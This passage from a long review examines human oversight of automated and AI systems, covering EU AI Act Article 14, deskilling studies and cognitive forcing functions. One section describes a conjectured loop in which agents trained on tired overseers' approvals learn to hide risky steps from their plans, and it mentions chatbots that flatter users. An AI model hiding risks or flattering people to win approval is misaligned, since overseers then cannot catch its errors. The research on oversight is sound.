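Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes software that recognises faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks are a sensible precaution, since monitoring in pairs did not help in Skitka's experiment. But two officers who each compare the same pair of similar faces could easily make the same mistake, so they would still need independent evidence, such as the bank records in the West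 Fargo case.

Perez objects that Article 14 requires providers to build in a stop control but doesn't specify who may use it, on what evidence, or what happens if it fails. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence an overseer needs, and it doesn't specify when use may resume.

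Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The 2026 amendment set these dates and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council attributed the difficulties in implementing the Act partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

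Some systems may remain outside the rules for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate provision for systems used by public authorities. A company could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and use it for years without an overseer who can stop it.

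### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't do what most of these policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

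There is plenty of evidence for the first part of his argument, such as the many dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

A poor human check can still be much better than none. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians chose the right treatment for half of the conditions that the AI got wrong, whereas software acting alone would have been wrong every time. Better design can improve the check, as more informative approval prompts did in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that people in the loop can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as justifying a decision or protecting the dignity of those it affects.

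But Green's argument is also about which systems governments choose to use. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and an agency will adopt it only if at most 2% of final decisions are wrong. If the agency assumes that overseers catch 90% of the errors, it expects 1% of decisions to be wrong and adopts the algorithm. If they actually catch about 20%, as people with an AI assistant did in the study that Illingworth describes, about 8% of decisions will be wrong. The overseers still make the algorithm safer than it would be alone, but the agency adopted it only because it overestimated them. If its previous method was wrong in 3% of cases, the public is worse off.

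Article 14 is less open to this criticism than a rule that only requires a person to be present. It adds oversight to the Act's other safety requirements and requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as a demand for evidence. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could formally comply with a stop button and a warning about automation bias. Whether regulators will ask for test results depends largely on the technical standards, which were already late when the EU postponed the rules.

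## How reliance on automation erodes skill

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to choose competent overseers, but these overseers may lose their skills over time because automation takes over the work that would have kept them in practice.

### Three kinds of loss

People use the word "deskilling" for three different problems. An experienced worker's skill can decay through lack of use. A newcomer who has always had automation may never acquire the skill. And a skilled worker may know too little about the case in front of them, because the automation did the work that would have taught them about it.

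Someone whose skill has decayed is slower to notice that something looks wrong, and may feel too unsure to override the system. A newcomer may notice nothing, because they don't know what a right answer looks like. If they do reject the system's answer, they may not have a better one. Even a highly skilled programmer reviewing an agent's code can miss a fault because they don't know why the agent built it that way. Finding out takes time, and practice on other code won't help.

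Most studies of skill loss test how well people work after researchers take the automation away. This matters when a person has to take over, but it doesn't directly test whether people can catch the automation's errors. A doctor could get worse at finding growths unaided and still be good at rejecting the software's false markings.

### Hand control and thinking in the cockpit

In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues tested pilots who had not flown for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with and without automation.

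The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they lost track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next.

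The experimenters also made instruments fail, after secretly turning off the warnings that would normally announce it.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

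Nearly every pilot noticed each of the faults, so their trouble was with checking and correcting them. The airspeed failure resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the failure.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and so lost the skill. That is plausible, but mind-wandering during the session could also have caused the errors directly. The study also has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it shows that their skills were weak but not how much they had declined.

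Manual flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots lack practice both because they fly less often and because they use automation heavily, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from automation.

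Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined, and if they don't, they have little reason to ask for practice. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

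### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

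The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With AI, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing results with and without AI in the later period alone would therefore suggest that the software raised the rate by about three points, even though the doctors' rate had been higher before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors in those trials also got worse on the days without it.

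But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors hurried.

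Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these were rare.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades, especially for doctors who were still doing about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse quickly.

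A newer trial fits this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
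|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any harm may be temporary. Their result is inconclusive because the figures for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of up to about five points, and because AI never improved these doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

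### Programmers learning a new library

Newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with, so the best evidence comes from experiments that give AI to only some learners. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

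Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error in code. Of all the questions, these are the closest to what an overseer does. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

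Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
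| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

By these figures, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that asking for explanations doubles what people learn, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were more curious or more able may have asked better questions. The 86% comes from two people. The randomised comparison is much stronger evidence, although it measured understanding only minutes after the task, and the programmers were told to work as fast as they could.

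Other experiments have found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did slightly better than others on a test a week later, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had modified code by hand during training, which may have helped them understand it. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

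Larger and more natural data have the same problem as the six patterns, which is that struggling learners may lean on AI more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had made the rosters of elite contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are too small and company data record what people produce but not what they learn.

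### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents lose judgement in the same way. They say that someone who approves an agent's work all day has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives or solve problems, and so gets worse at the critical thinking that approval requires.

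AI systems can add a feedback loop that the process plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers train many of these systems on human feedback. If they count a tired overseer's approval as a success, training may favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These summaries and plans then make careful review even less likely.

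Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's plan includes a risky step, and overseers approve the plan 60% of the time if the agent points out the risk. If the agent doesn't mention the risk, alert overseers usually find it anyway and approve only 40% of the time, while tired ones approve 95% of the time. Training on the alert overseers' approvals would reward the agent for disclosing the risk, but training on the tired ones' approvals would reward it for hiding the risk, even though no developer wanted that.

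Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links is uneven.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Relying on AI weakens people's skills | Observed in some studies of doctors and learners but not in others, and none of these people were overseeing agents |
| Overseers approve more bad actions as a session goes on | Observed among Anthropic's testers |
| Developers train on human approval | Well established for ratings of a model's answers, but conjectured for approvals of an agent's actions |
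| Systems learn to please people at the expense of accuracy | Observed in chatbots that flatter their users, but conjectured for agents' plans |
| Those plans weaken overseers further | Conjectured |

The second link concerns fatigue, which sleep or a change of task might cure, so it can't support the claim of a lasting loss. The third link may also weaken, because approvals from tired people would have less influence on training if developers relied less on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, though they see this as a further loss of human correction. Developers who do use approvals can check them against an independent measure of whether the action was right, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

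### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They cite people's reports of their own fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

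The brain study adds little, since people who do less of a task would show less brain activity whether or not they had lost any ability. The difference between judging a document and authorising an action is a better argument. Aviation also gives reason for doubt, because the pilots in Casner's study still struggled without automation, even though airlines have had decades to adapt to it, with regular training and testing.

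Overseers can adapt to automation without keeping every old skill. They need the skills to catch and correct the system's errors, which may be far fewer. Flying has become safer with automation even as pilots have lost practice, and few people would bring back manual navigation on every flight to preserve that skill.

### Keeping skills in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, retrain periodically, and rotate between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. They offer little direct evidence that this works for people who oversee agents. Doctors at the Polish clinics were in effect already rotating, since they did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused the fall in detection, alternating days with and without it did not prevent the fall. The Norwegian results are weak evidence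 that a longer spell without AI would work better, but neither study compared schedules.

How often people need to practise depends on how fast the skill fades. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses a simple model in which skill after a time t without practice is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of forgetting. Suppose that a pilot should never fall below 80% of full skill. If diagnosing faults is a skill that halves in a year without practice, the pilot needs a session about every four months. If hand control takes three years to halve, one session a year is nearly enough. These rates are invented, and Leonidov's training programme is itself untested. But Casner's results suggest that thinking skills do fade faster, and Leonidov notes that current rules don't require manual flying practice more often than the annual checks.

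Simulators let people practise rare failures safely, but what they practise matters. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better when the instruments failed than pilots who hadn't. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures but not to investigate new ones.

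Pilots also face obstacles to practicing on real flights. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because the airline's monitoring software might flag a deviation. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommends balancing automation with manual flying, but its advice isn't binding.

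Practicing without automation can also harm the people the practice is supposed to protect. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than before they had it. A clinic that turned off the AI to train these doctors would lose some of that benefit, so it might do better to train them on recorded examinations.

Organisations may find it hard to make people practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did.

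Practice also can't teach an overseer the details of a particular case. The overseer has to do some of the work on the case to learn those, for instance by reaching a judgement before seeing the system's answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people do their own reasoning when they make a decision.

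## Making people judge before they accept

Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before AI designers did. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules requiring doctors to exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Forcing functions interrupt people while they are deciding, unlike a course on automation bias, which tries to change how they will decide later. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence from medicine that interrupting people improves their diagnoses more than teaching them about bias does.

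### Five forcing functions

The most direct method is to make people record their own answer before the system shows its answer. This is meant to make a doctor, for example, look at a scan to decide whether it is clear, and then notice if the software disagrees. The method becomes less effective when people enter a placeholder and wait for the software's answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a 2025 workshop paper, that people who do commit to an answer are anchored to it when they interpret the system's output.

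Advice on demand stays hidden until the user asks for it. This is also meant to get users to examine the case themselves again. But users can click for the advice immediately, and that click can easily become a routine part of opening a case. Requiring a click did little to restore people's caution in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

A forced wait gives people time to look before they accept advice. Buçinca and her co-workers expected people to form a guess while they waited and then compare it with the advice, which is possible only if the wait comes before the advice. If the delay is on the "Accept" button instead, people have nothing to work out because they already have the answer. Either kind of wait becomes less effective when people spend the time on something else.

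Requiring users to give a reason for accepting advice is meant to restore the check against evidence, since they have to find something that supports the answer. Over time, the reason becomes a stock phrase such as "The system is usually right," which would fit every case, so the requirement is useful only if users must cite evidence from the case at hand.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that requiring people to justify departing from a system's recommendation makes it harder for them to disagree. A hospital that wants doctors to scrutinise its software should be wary of a form that requires a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting one.

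A challenge requires people to respond to a question or to contrary evidence before going on. It is meant to improve how they check the system's advice and how they decide whether to intervene, because people may follow advice without considering what would count against it. If challenges appear too often, people are likely to learn to click through them, as they do with approval prompts. Challenges probably lose their effect faster if any answer is accepted.

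### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these methods on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour.

A simulated AI recommended which ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a low-carbohydrate one instead. People could often have caught this by looking at the photograph.

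Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different set-up in each block. In some blocks, people had no AI. In others, they saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence if it was low. In the forcing conditions, they either answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it while being told that the AI was processing the image.

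| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best choice of both when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

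The forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice about the ingredient, but recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost because of it. They did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on nine questions in twelve, the averages imply that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. This calculation is rough because the published averages are adjusted, but it suggests that people also rejected more of the good advice.

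The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than clicking a button or waiting, though one might expect it to because it requires people to do more.

Users rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose the one whose users accept the most errors.

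The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring group and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring group, though the second increase could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions could widen the gap between the groups, because the higher-scoring group already did better.

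That worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, the two groups improved by similar amounts, the first from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. The paper also doesn't report a direct test of whether the groups' gains differed. Oddly, only the people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less than the ordinary designs.

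### Radiologists who saw the AI first or second

Experts might respond differently, since they have a judgement worth recording. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis. The researchers chose images on which other radiologists had disagreed.

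Radiologists who saw the AI's advice first reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who made their own judgement first reported 65%. The advice-first group reported more of the flagged findings whether or not the AI was right. On the findings where the correct answer was least in dispute, the advice-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). Overall accuracy was 91% for the advice-first group, 90% for the judgement-first group and 94% for the AI alone.

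Recording a diagnosis first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individuals varied so much that the averages could hide a real difference.

The judgement-first radiologists were protected from the AI's errors largely because they hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its assessment, and revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. Yet the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the final disagreements. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side is right in any disagreement. The AI was 94% accurate, the radiologists were 90% accurate, and they ended up disagreeing on 11% of findings.

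The experiment was a limited test of judging first, for two reasons. The form had "no" already filled in for all 33 findings, so radiologists could record a finding as absent without ever thinking about it. The order also made almost no difference for findings that would need urgent treatment. Of those that the AI flagged, the advice-first group reported 67% and the judgement-first group 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for these findings anyway, leaving little for a forcing function to improve.

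Earlier studies of people without special expertise also found small effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues report that in a study by Green and Chen, recording a prediction first improved accuracy only marginally. In an earlier study of their own, Fogliato and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy or in anchoring on the AI.

### One scan under two procedures

Suppose a chest scan contains a small nodule and the software reports the scan as clear. Under an advice-first procedure, the clinician sees "clear", looks over the scan with that in mind and signs the report. The error goes uncorrected unless the clinician happens to notice the nodule.

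Under a judgement-first procedure, the clinician has to record an answer before seeing the software's. If they find the nodule and stick to their answer, they have caught the error. It can still pass in several ways:

- The clinician searches and misses the nodule too. The software then agrees, which looks like confirmation.
- The clinician enters "clear" as a placeholder without searching. The hospital's records can't distinguish this from an honest miss.
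- The clinician finds the nodule and records it, but gives way when the software disagrees.

The two procedures also let through different errors. Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 90% of scans and the software on 94%, with independent errors. In 1,000 scans, both are right on 846, only the software on 94, only the clinician on 54, and neither on 6. Suppose also that judgement-first clinicians switch to the software's answer in 5% of disagreements, as the radiologists did, while advice-first clinicians adopt it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

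| Per 1,000 scans | Advice-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors that pass, out of 60 | 33 | 9 |
| Clinician's errors that remain although the software was right, out of 94 | 47 | 89 |
| Wrong final answers | 80 | 98 |

When the clinician judges first, they reject far more of the software's errors, but they also reject most of its help, so the patients are worse off overall. If the software were less accurate than the clinician, the patients would be better off with the clinician judging first.

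The hospital could do much better than either by independently checking each disagreement, for example against an older scan. If the check settled 90% of the example's 148 disagreements correctly, only about 21 of the 1,000 final answers would be wrong. The 90% figure is optimistic, since disputed scans are probably harder than average. The judgement-first procedure makes these checks possible because it records the clinician's separate answer.

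Clinicians may not make that check unless somebody requires it. When radiologists in Fogliato's study reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI first. Those who judged first may have felt surer of their answer because they had already committed to it.

### Questions about a language model's plan

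When an AI suggests an ingredient or a finding, it gives a single answer. An AI agent often presents a plan instead, which takes longer to read and gives the user less to compare with their own judgement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its errors.

The study's 214 participants, in Britain and the United States, reviewed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

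Everyone first rated how ready the output was to use. One group then clicked "Proceed". A second group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the task. A third picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth did both. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the error.

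People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and the paper's abstract presents that question as the most effective at reducing overreliance. But the difference was significant only against the what-if group, who accepted the most. No group did significantly better than the people who just clicked "Proceed". With only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

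As printed, an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants shows that the assumptions group's feedback was less accurate than the "Proceed" group's, and that people did better on flawed plans than on sound ones. Both findings reverse the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, this analysis favours the assumptions question, but the pairwise comparisons reported with it still show no significant difference between that question and "Proceed".

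The questions didn't significantly increase people's reported workload. People who answered both questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one, although answering both didn't significantly improve their feedback. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people liked the useful designs less, so in both cases users' opinions were a poor guide to whether a forcing function worked.

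Answering the assumptions question could also easily become a formality. The question offered ready-made answers written by GPT-4o, and any answer let the user continue. On average, participants answered it for several steps when only one was compulsory, so they weren't answering just to get past it. But they were in a one-hour session with five tasks, and had been told that good feedback could earn a bonus. Someone who reviews plans all day might behave differently.

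In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that the questions led some people to go back to the source documents and to steps in the plan that they had skipped. This may be the most promising result, because people need to do this to check a plan. One person noticed that a plan assumed access to information that the task did not supply. Another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

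### Weak and strong automation bias

Which forcing function might help depends on why the person would otherwise accept a wrong answer. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, at Delft University of Technology, distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, people follow the system without checking easily available evidence against it. In the strong kind, they have paid attention to that evidence, and perhaps reached their own judgement, but follow the system anyway.

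One cited example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 medical students used simulated prescribing software. The students made more errors when the software gave wrong advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. A rule that makes people look up this information before accepting advice might help.

Judging first would do less to counter strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of the pathology experts who abandoned 38 correct judgements after seeing wrong AI advice. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people judged whether another player would cooperate and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming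 from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. However, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong medical advice did harm whatever its label, so people's special deference to machines may depend on the task.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as misplaced deference, which undermines the reason for having a human involved. If a doctor's only justification for accepting a system's output is its past reliability, the doctor has added nothing to the decision about this patient.

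Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that people who defer may just doubt themselves, and that deferring to a better judge is rational. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has too little data on gig workers but still accepts its result for one of them. The officer ignores a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

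The reply works for the loan officer, but it doesn't justify calling it bias every time someone abandons a correct judgement. If Fogliato's radiologists had deferred to the AI in every disagreement, they would have given up a correct judgement about a third of the time and still been more accurate overall. To show that people deferred too much, researchers need to know how often the system is right when it and the person disagree, and whether the person had a reason to doubt it in that case.

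The distinction also leaves out people who look at the evidence without taking it in, as some students did in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues. These people are not negligent in the ordinary sense, and they do not knowingly defer.

### Reflection machines

A reflection machine generates questions about the user's decision instead of offering its own. Pim Haselager and colleagues proposed it for doctors who use diagnostic software. Holmberg and colleagues describe it as basing its questions on the patient's data and the doctor's own analysis. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, for instance, the questions might be how that fits with a normal temperature, or which other diagnosis would explain the cough. The doctor has to answer before continuing but can keep the diagnosis.

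Making people judge before they accept is a more demanding form of answering a challenge. It targets both kinds of automation bias, because it can prompt a doctor to look at evidence they haven't consulted, or make them explain why they are setting aside evidence they have seen. It takes at least a little time, so it wouldn't help a driver in an emergency.

People may defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the machine asks questions and doesn't supply facts, but that seems too optimistic. A tired doctor may well read the question "Have you considered heart failure?" as a recommendation. If the machine raises no question about a diagnosis, the doctor may also take this as approval.

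Jovchevski and colleagues accept that answering compulsory questions could become another form of rubber-stamping. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user wrote, which language models could now generate. But they add that, over months of use, a person and a model may adapt to each other and settle into superficial exchanges. A hospital would therefore have to test a reflection machine again after its novelty had worn off.

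They argue for reflection machines in their paper but report no trial of them. Some indirect support comes from *Is That Clear?* (2026), which cites earlier work showing that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. A reflection machine, however, questions the user's own decision rather than a model's answer.

Other recent proposals for cognitive friction are also untested. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "rebutting defeaters", which automatically show evidence against a recommendation, such as laboratory results that fit a different diagnosis. They concede that too many could overload people or teach them to ignore the evidence. Xu and colleagues propose having several AI systems debate, with one acting as devil's advocate, and leaving the user to decide between them. They warn that models that are too similar would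 produce only a pseudo-debate. Their paper describes how to measure users' mental effort through eye movements, pupil size and brain activity, but reports no such measurements.

Even a successful trial of one of these designs might not predict how it would work in an organisation. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper that offers only an argument, La Rosa and Beretta observe that most research on friction has concerned one person using one AI system. They suspect that a forcing function that helps in that setting could be ineffective or even harmful where several people share a decision. In a hospital, for example, a junior doctor might record a careful judgement before seeing the software's answer, but a consultant might then see only the final report, with no sign that the junior doctor and the software had disagreed.

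## Showing a system's limits and testing its overseers

The consultant in that example can't ask about the disagreement because the report doesn't show it. Seamful design would include the disagreement in the report. People may still ignore what a system shows them, so some organisations also test their overseers by planting faults for them to find.

### From invisible computers to visible seams

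Seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, a research programme at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center based on the idea that each person would use many small computers. Mark Weiser, who led it, wanted these computers to be as unobtrusive as a good pencil. Yet in *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Weiser (1994) called "seamless" a misleading concept and gave the goal as "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". He thought it was easy to make everything the same but hard to let different things work together while remaining themselves.

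Wireless bandwidth changes as people move around, and Weiser asked how much of this variation a designer should hide. For portable devices with weak batteries, he suggested colouring each button according to how much power it would use.

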